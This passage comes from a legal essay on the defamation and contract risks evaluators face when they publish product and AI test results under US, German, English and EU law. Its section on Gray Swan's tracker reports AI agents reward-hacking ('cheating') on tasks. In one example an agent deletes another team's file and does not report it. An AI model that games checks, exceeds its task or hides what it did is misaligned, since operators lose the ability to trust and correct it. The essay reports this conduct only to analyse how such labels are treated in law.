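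The Digital Media Law Project's *Distinguishing Fact from Opinion* welcomed the protection in *ONY* but argued that the court had made the boundary between fact and opinion even less clear. *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims* (2023) points out that courts seem to treat scientific claims as opinion when they are addressed to experts and as fact when they appear in ordinary consumer advertising. That may be reasonable, since consumers read such claims differently, but the distinction is hard to apply to AI evaluations. Machine-learning researchers, corporate buyers and journalists may all read a public leaderboard, and only some of them can judge the method.

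### Publishing outside a journal

Data Colada is a blog whose authors check other academics' research. In 2021 they examined several studies by Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School, and later accused her of research fraud. Gino, who denies falsifying data, sued them and Harvard for $25 million. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed her defamation claims against both, finding that she had not plausibly made her case (Byrne, 2024, *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino’s Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada*).

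The dismissal followed a principle that the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to apply. The ACLU's *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* describes it as a First Amendment rule that protects opinions if the speakers disclose the facts behind them. The bloggers' lawyer likewise described their posts as scientific conclusions based on disclosed facts. The judge used similar reasoning about the retraction notices Harvard had sent to journals. According to Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor’s Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024), he found that the notices did not directly accuse Gino of fraud and explained Harvard's basis at length. Her contract claim against Harvard survived.

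The case is encouraging for evaluators who publish on their own websites, because an accusation of fraud is more damaging than almost anything a test report would contain. But one trial judge decided it, and other courts do not have to follow that decision. The defense was also expensive even though the bloggers won early, and supporters donated more than $378,000 for it.

A suit by ShotSpotter came closer to AI. ShotSpotter sells police a network of microphones that detects gunfire. Software filters the sounds, and human reviewers then decide whether they are gunshots. In July 2021, VICE published an article headlined "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI." ShotSpotter sued over 15 statements in the article, in an editor's tweets and on a podcast, and asked for about $300 million.

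The Delaware Superior Court's *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022) dismissed the suit for several reasons:

- **Fair report.** California law, which the court applied to this issue, protects fair and accurate reports of official proceedings. A ShotSpotter engineer had testified that staff changed a classification on a customer's instruction, and that this "happens all the time." VICE could therefore write about a pattern of alterations.
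- **Opinion with links.** The editor had tweeted that police asked the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air," and he called one case "Blatant corruption." Each tweet linked to the article, an excerpt from it or court testimony, so readers could judge his interpretation for themselves.
- **Substantial truth.** VICE had called the evidence "untested." Illinois courts had not in fact tested it, and the article also told readers that courts had admitted ShotSpotter evidence in 190 cases.
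- **No actual malice.** ShotSpotter pointed to omissions, a story line chosen in advance, a financial motive and a refusal to retract. The court replied that careless reporting is not the same as recklessness about the truth.

VICE later corrected the article. It had relied on a defense lawyer's court filing to report that ShotSpotter moved the location of the gunfire by a mile in one murder case. SoundThinking, as the company now calls itself, quotes an editor's note saying that ShotSpotter had not done so. The company had identified the same intersection in its first alert and its later forensic report. VICE won the lawsuit despite this serious mistake.

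An AI evaluator could use only part of VICE's defense. The fair report rule would cover an article about a court case over a chatbot, but not one about the evaluator's own experiments. For that, the evaluator would have to rely on truth, disclosed evidence and the actual malice rule.

### When a label is a statement of fact

Enigma and Malwarebytes sell competing programs that remove malware. According to Enigma, Malwarebytes' program began blocking Enigma's products in October 2016 and flagging them as "malicious," "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs." Enigma sued for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. A trial judge dismissed the case because he considered the labels opinions.

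In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), two of three judges reasoned that when a security company calls a program "malicious" or a "threat," customers will probably understand that the program is malware. They considered that largely a question of objective fact, because it depends on whether somebody wrote the program to do harm. But they considered "potentially unwanted" too vague to prove or disprove.

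Judge Patrick Bumatay argued in dissent that the labels cover a range of software features with no clear line between acceptable and malicious, and that security companies would now risk a lawsuit whenever a court disagreed with their classifications. His concern also applies to AI testing, where many labels depend on a threshold someone chose. The majority answered that Enigma still had to prove the labels false at a later stage.

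When the case returned to the trial court, Malwarebytes argued that it had published its definitions and criteria, so no reasonable customer would be misled. *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?* (2024) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground in June 2024. Enigma said it had received hundreds of complaints, some from users who thought its products were malware. A definition on a methodology page may therefore not protect a label that many readers misunderstand.

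*Enigma* shows a legal risk mainly for testers who also sell something. The Lanham Act claim requires a false statement of fact in a commercial advertisement that is likely to mislead buyers, influence their purchases and injure the plaintiff. The Ninth Circuit did not list knowing that the statement was false as a requirement. A nonprofit that only publishes research would be difficult to sue this way. A developer that advertises a rival's poor safety scores would be easier to sue, as would a testing company that sells a remedy next to the bad result. Malwarebytes allegedly placed its warnings near an "Upgrade Now" button.

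Damages can be large. In a dispute between two companies over the advertising of a clinical test, a jury awarded Guardant $75 million in damages and $175 million in punitive damages against Natera, according to *court upholds nine-figure verdict in false advertising case* (2025).

Whether a rating counts as opinion or fact also depends on its form. The Ninth Circuit contrasted *Enigma* with its earlier decision in *Ariix v. NutriSearch*, which involved ratings of nutritional supplements. In *Ariix*, it had treated a five-star comparison as opinion but a "Medal of Achievement" as a possible statement of fact, because the medal depended on criteria that a product either met or did not. By the same logic, "certified safe" would be easier to challenge than three stars out of five. The court especially criticized reviewers who falsely claim to be independent and rig their ratings for money.

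### An invented test with a 12% failure rate

In a hypothetical test, a nonprofit sends 1,000 prompts to a chatbot, and its graders mark 120 answers as unsafe. It reports a failure rate of 12%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 14%. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.03 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of about two points on either side. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts the nonprofit drew, but not for a badly chosen pool of prompts or mistakes in grading.

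If the nonprofit publishes its prompts, scoring rules and results, the developer could challenge the count, for instance by showing that the graders marked only 80 answers as unsafe, or try to prove that the nonprofit invented some of the data. A developer that is a public figure would also have to prove actual malice, and a disparagement claim would require proof of financial loss. Arguing that the prompts were unfair or the graders too strict would probably fail, as Pacira's arguments did. The nonprofit would have less protection if it wrote that the chatbot "endangers 12% of its users," because it tested prompts and did not study users.

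Now suppose that the original 1,000 prompts were everyday questions and drew only 30 unsafe answers. The staff rewrote the harmless ones until the total reached 120, then published 12% as the failure rate in ordinary use. The actual rate was 3%, so the report overstated it fourfold. The developer could argue that "ordinary use" falsely describes the method, and the protection in *ONY* depends on an accurate description. The nonprofit's logs would show that the staff knew what they had done, which is strong evidence of actual malice. NBC made a similar mistake when it hid the incendiary devices on the GM truck. The nonprofit could much more safely publish the same 120 failures as red-teaming results if it explained that testers kept rewriting the prompts until the model failed.

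In a third version, the nonprofit reports the original test honestly under the headline "Popular chatbot is dangerous." A court would probably call the headline opinion, because "dangerous" is a loose word and the 12% figure and the method appear beneath it. The Delaware Superior Court cited an earlier case in which a fact-checker had labeled a commentator's post "Hoax Alert." The court in that case decided that readers would take the phrase as a warning about inaccurate information, not as an accusation of deliberate lying.

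A more specific headline would be riskier. If the nonprofit had defined "dangerous" as a failure rate above 15%, the headline would be false by the nonprofit's own standard. "Uniquely dangerous" would imply that the nonprofit had tested the alternatives, and the jury in the Isuzu case found that phrase false.

### Gray Swan and the word "cheat"

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests that ranks 20 models by how often they "cheat" to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker attaches this strong word to a measured rate, the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%.

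In everyday English, "cheating" suggests dishonesty. AI researchers also use it more narrowly to mean reward hacking, in which a model satisfies an automated check without doing the task properly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines the term this way. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, used the word for models that exceeded the scope of a task or broke the rules of a test. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that the institute found rates between 7.8% and 14.1% in five models and cautioned that the behavior did not imply a humanlike intention to deceive.

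An established technical meaning can help either side in a lawsuit. Under the reasoning in *Enigma*, it makes the label more like a statement of fact, which a developer can try to disprove. It also gives the tester a standard for showing that the label is true. Disagreement is most likely over borderline behavior. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, Faisal writes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and then finished without reporting it. A developer might call that carelessness rather than cheating. If readers know what happened, they can decide whether "cheating" is the right word, and a court would have good reason to treat the word as opinion.

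Disclosure is harder for AI tests than for the studies in *ONY* and *Pacira*. Gray Swan publishes its methodology but keeps the test items private so that they do not enter training data and spoil later results. Readers therefore cannot check most of the individual judgments behind a score. Such an evaluator could publish a sample of retired items, or let an independent expert examine the full set and report on it.

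News coverage can also change the claim. Faisal wrote that Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed the system in 62.8% of scenarios, but the percentage refers to runs. There were only 25 scenarios, and 62.8% of 25 is 15.7. Constantin's (2026) headline for the British results, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, was accurate, since each of the five models cheated at least once, but readers could not tell from it that the highest rate was about one attempt in seven. Cawley's (2026) headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, added a prediction about more serious settings, which a court would be likely to treat as opinion. Evaluators are generally responsible for their own words and not for a journalist's, so it is worth stating the unit of measurement in the press release.

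### Changing models and disputed scores

A developer that sues over a test result normally has to prove that it was false when the evaluator published it. That can be difficult because developers often update a model without changing its name. Suppose the developer in the invented example reruns the 1,000 prompts two months later and gets 40 unsafe answers, a rate of 4%. The new rate may mean that the first test was wrong, that the developer has fixed the problem, or that different settings produced different answers. Only a test of the original version under the original conditions would show which explanation is right, and often only the developer can still run one.

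The evaluator benefits from this uncertainty as long as the report names the version, the settings and the date. "The March 3 version gave 120 unsafe answers" remains true after an update, while "the chatbot fails 12% of the time" may not. Saved copies of the prompts and answers matter more than in most product testing because the evaluator may never be able to repeat the experiment.

The developer could also dispute the scoring. If it persuades a court that 30 of the 120 answers were harmless, the failure rate falls to 9%, which is outside the published interval. The report still might not be false, because the nonprofit had said that 120 answers were unsafe under its own scoring rules. The developer would have a stronger case if it showed that the graders had not followed those rules.

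Researchers who measure the same kind of behavior can get very different figures. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) compares estimates of cheating on cybersecurity tests. A US government audit found it in 0.3% of logs, another study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts, and his own experiment found it in 37.1% of successful attempts. The audit counted all logs and the other two counted only successes, so the figures are not directly comparable. A developer could use the spread to attack a high figure, but the spread would also help the evaluator argue that the question is one of the unsettled scientific disputes that *ONY* keeps out of court.

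### Would a large developer be a public figure?

A developer suing for defamation must prove actual malice if it is a public figure, but in many states only negligence if it is not. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized two main kinds of public figure. Some are famous or powerful enough to be public figures for all purposes, while others are public figures only in a particular public controversy because they have taken a prominent part in it.

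A leading AI developer would probably qualify as a public figure, at least in disputes about the safety of its models. These companies publish their own safety results, and their executives argue in public about how governments should regulate AI. They can also reply to a critical report and expect newspapers to cover the reply. However, a company can argue that selling a popular product is not the same as joining a public controversy, and courts have not settled on one test for whether a corporation is a public figure.

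*ShotSpotter* does not resolve the question. The Delaware Superior Court applied the actual malice rule because the company never argued that it was a private figure, and its own complaint cited news stories that praised it for saving lives. A small firm that adapts an open model for dentists' offices would have a much stronger claim to be a private figure.

Even a private company would face obstacles in a disparagement suit. The Third Circuit has said that New Jersey's version of the claim requires malice and a financial loss. A small firm may find the loss easier to prove, because a bad score for its only product could explain a sudden fall in sales. A large developer would have to separate the score's effect from the effects of price changes, new releases and competition, much as Isuzu had to explain its own memo about the Trooper.

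## How do British, German and EU rules treat testers?

Readers in Europe can see a report published online, so a developer may be able to sue there even if the evaluator works in the United States. European courts do not apply the actual malice rule, so an honest mistake can carry more legal risk for a tester there. German courts look mainly at how the tester ran the test. English courts usually expect the tester to prove a defense, and one of the available defenses covers only peer-reviewed journal articles.

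### Ski bindings, chocolate and smoke detectors

The West German government created Stiftung Warentest, a consumer-testing foundation, in 1964. In November 1969 its magazine, *test*, compared ski safety bindings, and a leading German manufacturer sued. The Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest court for civil cases, ruled on the case on December 9, 1975, and set out when a product test is lawful. BDI, the federation of German industry, counts the ruling as the first of two landmark decisions on the foundation's work.

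The ruling requires a tester to be neutral, competent and objective. A tester is objective if it makes a real effort to get the right result, even if the result turns out to be wrong. Such a tester has wide discretion over which products to compare, what to measure and how much each measurement counts toward the grade. The method and conclusions only have to be defensible, so a manufacturer cannot win just by showing that another good laboratory would have worked differently. The Munich I Regional Court applied the same standard in January 2023 when it dismissed a company's suit over a test report, according to the judgment in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2023).

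This discretion did not protect Stiftung Warentest in its dispute with the chocolate maker Ritter Sport. In late November 2013 the foundation graded Ritter's whole-hazelnut chocolate "deficient" because the ingredient list described a flavoring, piperonal, as natural. Ritter insisted that it used only naturally derived piperonal. It obtained an injunction on November 28, and the Munich Higher Regional Court rejected the foundation's appeal in September 2014.

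Stiftung Warentest's test failed in court over its claim that the piperonal in Ritter's chocolate was chemically produced and therefore not a natural flavoring, a claim recorded by Clifford Chance (2014), the law firm for Ritter's flavoring supplier. *Ritter SPORT successfully defends appeal brought by Stiftung Warentest*, by Ritter's lawyers Gleiss Lutz, reports that the appeals court particularly criticized the foundation for failing to substantiate its claim to have detected synthetic piperonal. According to Gleiss Lutz, the lower court had accepted that the foundation had broad discretion in its assessments but found that the facts did not justify its statements about the piperonal.

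The supplier, Symrise (2014), took the decision as confirmation of its products' quality. But the proceedings were preliminary, and a spokesperson for the foundation told Just Food that no court had yet asked Ritter to prove that the piperonal was natural. Symrise had told a court that the piperonal came from the sassafras tree, but it bought the piperonal from a company it did not name.

An AI evaluator can make a similar mistake by inferring a hidden cause from a model's behavior. The evaluator can use logs to establish that a model reproduced 40 benchmark answers word for word. But the claim that the developer trained the model on those answers is about how the developer made the product, and often only the developer has the records that would confirm or refute it.

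German courts can also act quickly. Ritter got its injunction within days of the test report, whereas American judges very rarely ban a publication before trial. The penalties for breaking an injunction can be severe. In December 2014 the same Munich appeals court barred Stiftung Warentest from making the inaccurate claim that prosecutors were investigating people at a company on its list of dubious investments. According to LHR, the law firm that obtained the order, a breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months in prison.

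For decades, German testers had less reason to worry about damages. BDI noted that no final judgment had ever ordered Stiftung Warentest to pay any. But in April 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Frankfurt held the foundation liable in principle to Pyrexx, a maker of smoke detectors. The foundation had rated a Pyrexx detector "poor" in 2020 and withdrew the rating years later because inappropriate test conditions had put the product at a disadvantage. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026) reports that the foundation is liable for its own errors but not for those of outside laboratories.

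The case shows that the discretion from 1975 has limits even when nobody meant to harm the manufacturer. In AI testing, the nearest equivalent would be an evaluator who runs a model with the wrong settings and publishes the resulting poor score. The distinction between a tester's own errors and a laboratory's would also matter to evaluators who hire contractors to grade answers.

### Singh and Tesla in the English courts

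In April 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote in the *Guardian* that the British Chiropractic Association "happily promotes bogus treatments" for childhood conditions such as colic and asthma. The association sued Singh personally. A High Court judge read the words as a factual claim that the association knew the treatments were worthless. Singh would therefore have had to prove that the association was dishonest, which he said he had never alleged.

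The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *British Chiropractic Association v. Singh* (2010). It treated Singh's claim that there was no evidence for the treatments as an opinion, because judging whether evidence is good enough involves evaluation. The reasoning resembles that of the American rulings on medical journals, but Singh had written in a newspaper. The association dropped the case two weeks later, before it reached trial, but Singh had already spent two years on it.

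Tesla's suit against the BBC involved an actual product test. Tesla lent two Roadsters, its electric sports car, to the motoring program *Top Gear*. In an episode broadcast in 2008, the presenter Jeremy Clarkson contrasted Tesla's claimed range of 200 miles with 55 miles on the program's test track, as New Law Journal's *Motormouth cleared* (2013) recounts. Footage then showed people pushing a Roadster into a hangar, although Tesla said neither car had run out of charge.

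Tesla sued the BBC in 2011 for libel and for malicious falsehood, the English counterpart of product disparagement. By then, according to the judge, Tugendhat, in *Tesla Motors v BBC*, it could complain only about repeats shown after March 29, 2010, one of which had about 1.7 million viewers.

Tesla's libel claim depended on whether the program had accused the company of grossly misleading buyers about the car's range. The courts decided that viewers would not have drawn that conclusion (New Law Journal's *Libel and slander—Particulars—Defamatory meaning* (2013)). Viewers could see that Clarkson was driving hard on a track, in conditions very different from those on an ordinary road. For malicious falsehood, Tesla had to link the alleged falsehoods to a likely financial loss. Inforrm (2012) explains that Tesla could not separate that loss from the harm done by unfavorable statements that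 were true. In March 2013 the Court of Appeal agreed that Tesla had too little prospect of substantial damages to justify a trial (UK Human Rights Blog's *Top Gear up before Top Judges* (2013)).

The ruling helps red teamers whose audience can see that a test is extreme. Readers of a leaderboard can't see the test conditions unless the evaluator describes them next to the percentage.

### The Defamation Act 2013

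Singh's case helped a campaign for libel reform, and three years later the UK Parliament passed the *Defamation Act 2013*, which covers England and Wales. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own laws. Under the Act, a company that sues must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. But defendants who rely on truth still have to prove it, which could be difficult for an evaluator if the developer has since withdrawn the model version that failed the test.

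The **honest opinion** defense (section 3) covers a statement of opinion that indicates its basis, at least in general terms. An honest person must have been able to hold the opinion based on facts that existed at the time or on an earlier privileged statement, such as a peer-reviewed journal article. An evaluator can therefore rely on someone else's peer-reviewed article even if it later proves wrong. The defense fails if the defendant did not hold the opinion.

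The *Mail on Sunday* failed that last condition in the High Court case *Harcombe v ANL* (2024). In 2019 the newspaper had attacked two critics of statins, which are drugs that lower cholesterol. The court read the articles as condemning the critics as "pernicious" liars and found that Barney Calman, the health editor who wrote the articles, did not hold that opinion. After these findings the newspaper could not maintain its defenses of honest opinion or truth, according to 5RB's *Harcombe v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, a note from the barristers' chambers that represented the critics. An evaluator who called a developer's safety claims fraudulent but thought the developer was careless would fail the same condition.

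The public interest defense (section 4) applies if the statement concerned a matter of public interest and the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. This is the most useful defense for an evaluator who gets a fact wrong, and it does not depend on where the report appears. In the statin case, the judge, Nicklin (2024), accepted that the subject was of public interest and that Calman sincerely believed publication was too, but he found that belief unreasonable. Calman had relied on experts from one side of the dispute and let them review the main articles before publication. He also left out much of the evidence that the critics sent him in reply, even though the newspaper invited readers to decide for themselves.

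An AI evaluator can avoid Calman's mistakes by sending the findings to the developer before publication and printing the substance of its reply. Nicklin said that a publisher may still come down firmly on one side. Dated notes also help, and SMB's *The value of pre publication procedure* (2024) uses the case to argue for keeping them, because memory may be unreliable if a court later asks for the reasons behind a decision.

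The Act also bars courts from hearing a suit against someone who lives outside the United Kingdom unless they are satisfied that England and Wales is clearly the most appropriate place to sue. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts generally refuse to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as the First Amendment does, or the defendant would also have lost under American law.

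### Would a preprint or a blog post qualify as a journal article?

Section 6 of the Act protects statements in a scientific or academic journal, including an electronic one, if they concern a scientific or academic matter. The editor and at least one person with relevant expertise must independently review the statement's merit before publication. A claimant can defeat the protection by proving malice.

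The statin case was the first in which a court considered section 6, according to CMS's *Defamation update part two*. The newspaper had cited a paper in the medical journal *BMJ* on media coverage and the use of statins. Nicklin held that the reviewers had to be independent of the paper's authors but not of the journal, and he accepted a review by a committee that included the editor responsible for the paper.

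- **A preprint**, which is a paper that its authors post before peer review, would not qualify.
- **A web report** would not qualify either, even if several outside experts had checked it, because there is no journal and no journal editor.
- **An evaluator's blog** has the same problem, but a post can be protected if it fairly and accurately summarizes an article that already qualifies.

The protection for summaries matters because few people read journals. The critics of statins argued that it covered only summaries in the same journal, but Nicklin called that interpretation "absurd." An evaluator could therefore publish in a journal and then summarize the article on a blog. But the *Mail on Sunday* lost the protection for one paragraph because Calman had added that the media coverage in the study included public statements by the two critics. The paper had not found this, and Nicklin refused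 to cut out the added words and protect the rest of the paragraph.

AI researchers often publish in conference proceedings instead of journals. The Act does not define "journal," so it is unclear whether a court would accept peer-reviewed proceedings as one. Section 7 protects fair and accurate reports of scientific conferences and summaries of what they publish. This protection is more useful to a journalist who covers a talk than to the evaluator who gives it.

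### The EU directive against abusive lawsuits

In April 2024 the EU adopted Directive 2024/1069 to protect people who speak out or do research on matters of public interest. Its preamble excludes purely private disputes between a customer and a manufacturer but includes product disputes with a public element, such as a failure to meet safety standards. A safety test of a widely used AI model would very likely qualify.

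A defendant can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, and the claimant then has to substantiate it. The court can also make the claimant deposit money to cover the costs of the case. If the suit proves abusive, the court can order the claimant to pay the defendant's costs and impose a penalty. But "manifestly unfounded" is a narrower ground than California's, where the plaintiff must show a probability of winning, and Ritter Sport's claim would not have been dismissed on it.

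The directive applies only to civil cases with cross-border implications. It excludes a case if both parties are based in the country where the court sits and everything else relevant to the dispute is there too. The directive would apply if a Californian developer sued a Berlin laboratory in Berlin, but probably not if a German developer sued the same laboratory over a product sold only in Germany.

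If the developer sued the laboratory in California instead, German courts would have to refuse to enforce any judgment against the laboratory if the suit was manifestly unfounded or abusive. The laboratory could also seek compensation in Germany for an abusive suit. These provisions are valuable for European evaluators because many leading AI developers are American.

Member states had until May 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Malta did so in 2024, but at the end of 2025 most other governments were still preparing or debating their bills. The delay affects evaluators because one private party generally cannot enforce a directive against another until national law includes it. Britain is no longer in the EU, and its early-dismissal provisions, passed in 2023, cover only speech about economic crime.

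### Which design suits AI evaluation?

In the earlier invented example, a nonprofit sent a chatbot 1,000 prompts and reported 120 unsafe answers. Suppose that, unknown to anyone at the nonprofit, its automated grader had marked 40 harmless answers as unsafe, so the true failure rate was 8%, not 12%.

In the United States, a developer that counts as a public figure would lose, because an honest mistake is not actual malice. A German court would ask whether relying on that grader was defensible. A nonprofit that had people check a sample of the grades would have a good defence, while one that checked nothing could face an injunction and perhaps damages. In England the nonprofit would struggle to prove that the 12% figure was true, so it would probably rely on section 4, where its checks and its contact with the developer would again matter. If the figure had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal,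 section 6 would protect it despite the error.

The German standard fits AI evaluation best because most disputes over AI tests are about method, and evaluators can work out before publication whether their method is defensible. The standard applies equally well to web reports and magazines. Its main drawback is the work of validating graders, keeping logs and getting expert advice, which a large institute can manage more easily than a researcher working alone. The neutrality requirement could also be a problem for an evaluator with funding from the developer's rival.

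American law requires less of testers before publication, but a lawsuit can be very expensive even for a tester that wins without a trial, as Consumers Union did against Sharper Image. The British journal defense gives more certainty, since an editor can document the review. But the review delays publication, often by several months, during which people use the model without the tester's warning and the developer may replace it. That delay could be acceptable for a study of testing methods, but not for a leaderboard that changes with every new release.

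A better rule for AI evaluation would combine the German standard with the American burden of proof and a procedure for early dismissal. The evaluator would disclose its method and records, and the developer would have to show that no competent tester could defend them.

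## Can a contract forbid testing a product or publishing the results?

A contract can forbid both testing a product and publishing the results, but American law limits how far a company can enforce the ban. The most direct limit is a 2016 federal statute that voids clauses stopping individual customers from publishing reviews. The statute probably does not help most organizations, and it does not clearly protect the testing itself.

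A tester who has agreed by contract to publish nothing breaks that promise even if the published report is accurate. Unlike a defamation claim, a contract claim does not depend on the report being false. The company does not have to prove actual malice, and disclosing the test method is not a defense.

The Supreme Court dealt with a broken promise of this kind in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Newspapers had promised a source, Cohen, that they would keep his identity secret. They printed his name anyway, and his employer fired him the same day. Cohen could not sue for defamation because the stories were true, but the Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing over the promise. A federal court in California summarized the case in *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc.* (2024).

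A company suing over a contract still has to show that the tester agreed to it and broke a valid term, and that the company lost money as a result. In most of the disputes below, the outcome depended on one of these points.

### From a database test to a standard clause

No-benchmark clauses go back to a university project. In 1981 a group at the University of Wisconsin was finishing an experimental database machine called DIRECT and wanted to measure its speed. DeWitt recalls in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that there was no standard test, only a few that were designed for particular applications and hard to interpret, so the group wrote its own. Luu writes in *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking their database* that Oracle's database did unusually badly in the published comparisons that followed.

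Luu repeats a story that Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, tried to get DeWitt fired and then refused to hire Wisconsin graduates, but presents it as hearsay. The origin of the clause is better documented, as Dyck's *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (2002) and Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) both trace it to DeWitt's tests. After those tests, Oracle began forbidding customers to publish benchmarks of its databases, and most other database vendors copied the term.

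Databricks, a database vendor, blames the clause for the many published comparisons that do not name the systems tested. Buyers learn very little from such comparisons. The restriction has also spread beyond traditional databases. Dicken writes in *Transparency in benchmarking* that many cloud vendors restrict comparative tests, and that his own company, PlanetScale, used to do so.

Some companies have since dropped the clause, as Databricks did in 2021. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, made benchmarking reciprocal instead. Under its January 2020 terms, a customer who benchmarked AWS's services agreed that AWS could benchmark the customer's products and publish the results, even if the customer's own terms prohibited this. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) compared this to copyleft, a kind of software license that lets people reuse a program only if they share their version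 on the same terms. The AWS term is useful to a company whose rivals are also its customers. An independent tester has no product that a vendor would want to benchmark, so it cannot offer the same exchange.

### New York's case against Network Associates

In July 1999 an online magazine, *Network World Fusion*, compared six firewalls, programs that block unwanted network traffic. One of them was Gauntlet, made by Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked permission to review Gauntlet and been refused, but it published the review anyway. Gauntlet did poorly, and Network Associates protested, quoting a clause that appeared on many of its disks and on its download page.

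Under that clause, customers "shall not disclose the result of any benchmark test to any third party" without written approval. Under a separate line, they "will not publish reviews of this product without prior consent." The second ban was unusually broad because even a magazine review with no measurements would breach it.

New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, investigated Network Associates and took it to court. In January 2003, in *People v. Network Associates, Inc.*, the trial court found the company's wording deceptive. The company had introduced its restrictions as "rules and regulations" and told customers to read the license agreement too. The license did not contain the restrictions, and it stated that it was the entire agreement. A customer who read both could reasonably conclude that some outside authority had banned reviews. State law required only that the wording could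 deceive people, so Spitzer did not need to show that it had misled anyone.

The court permanently banned the wording. It also ordered Network Associates to notify the attorney general at least 30 days before using any other language that restricted reviews or test results. Spitzer had asked for a 50-cent penalty for each copy sold with the clause. The judge postponed a decision on the penalty until the company had counted the copies.

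FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) called the decision novel. But the ruling came from only a trial court, and it did not make no-benchmark clauses illegal in general. A company that put the same restriction plainly in its license would have avoided the problem that decided the case.

Vendors argue that requiring consent makes reviews more accurate, because they can give reviewers the latest version and its documentation. AI developers could make the same argument, because they replace models so often. During the investigation, however, Network Associates drafted a less restrictive notice that asked testers to contact the company and check that they had the current version. It did not require approval, although the attorney general found that some newer products still carried a ban. An AI developer could likewise ask evaluators to confirm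 the model version without claiming a veto over the results.

### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

NSS Labs tested security products, privately for the companies that made them and publicly for buyers. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired it to run a private test of Falcon, a program that detects attacks on computers. CrowdStrike was unhappy with the results, and more testing did not settle the disagreement. While the two companies were discussing a third round, NSS Labs said it also planned to test Falcon publicly.

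CrowdStrike sued on February 10, 2017, four days before NSS Labs was due to present its report at the RSA Conference, a large security event. It asked for an emergency order that would have stopped NSS Labs from using its software in any public test or publishing anything about CrowdStrike at all. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* (2017) describes three claims:

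- **Breach of contract.** The private agreement barred NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test. The judge was not convinced that NSS Labs had done so. It might have broken its promise to return or destroy the software, but that would not have caused the harm CrowdStrike feared from the report.
- **Interference with someone else's contract.** NSS Labs had obtained Falcon through another company, Constellation. CrowdStrike's standard terms prohibited customers from giving outsiders access, and also prohibited "any competitive analysis." The judge saw no evidence that NSS Labs had known about Constellation's contract. Any breach had also already happened, so an order could not prevent it.
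- **Theft of trade secrets.** NSS Labs had run a "black box" test, which measures how a product responds to attacks without examining how it works inside. The judge read the report and found no trade secrets in it.

The judge also doubted that the report would do irreparable harm, because CrowdStrike could answer it in public. If every company could block a test it disliked, NSS Labs would have struggled to stay in business. Readers also have little interest in old results for products that have since changed. The court refused the order on February 13, and NSS Labs published the next day, according to SecurityWeek (2017). Falcon received a "caution" rating.

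The decision is encouraging for testers, but the judge was ruling on an emergency request without full evidence and never decided whether the ban on competitive analysis was valid. The defense to the interference claim would also be hard for many AI evaluators to use, because developers publish their terms online and an evaluator who borrows a customer's account has probably read them.

The case ended in a confidential settlement in May 2019. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports that NSS Labs retracted the results and apologized, saying that the test was incomplete and that testers had not properly configured Falcon with its prevention features switched on. The Delaware judge had earlier described the same results as "likely true."

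NSS Labs made this admission as part of a settlement, so it may have agreed to the wording for reasons other than accuracy. Still, it named a specific mistake, which is a good argument for letting a developer comment on a test setup before publication. The mistake does not justify giving the developer a veto, because the developer could then suppress a well-run test as easily as a bad one.

NSS Labs closed on October 15, 2020, and blamed the pandemic, but a former employee quoted in SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020) said the company had been running out of cash before a private equity firm bought it in 2019. Some former staff suspected that legal costs had made things worse, but they did not know how much the company had spent. They mainly criticized an antitrust suit that NSS Labs had itself brought in 2018 against CrowdStrike, two other vendors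 and an industry standards group. NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike in 2019 and dropped the rest of the suit that December.

Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020) adds other explanations for the closure. Vikram Phatak, a former chief executive, blamed conflict within the private equity firm and regretted an expensive attempt to sell a software product alongside the testing. Another former employee said that vendors, who provided most of the revenue, had begun to consider the tests unreliable. Given these other possible causes, it is unclear whether CrowdStrike's lawsuit closed the laboratory.

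### The Consumer Review Fairness Act

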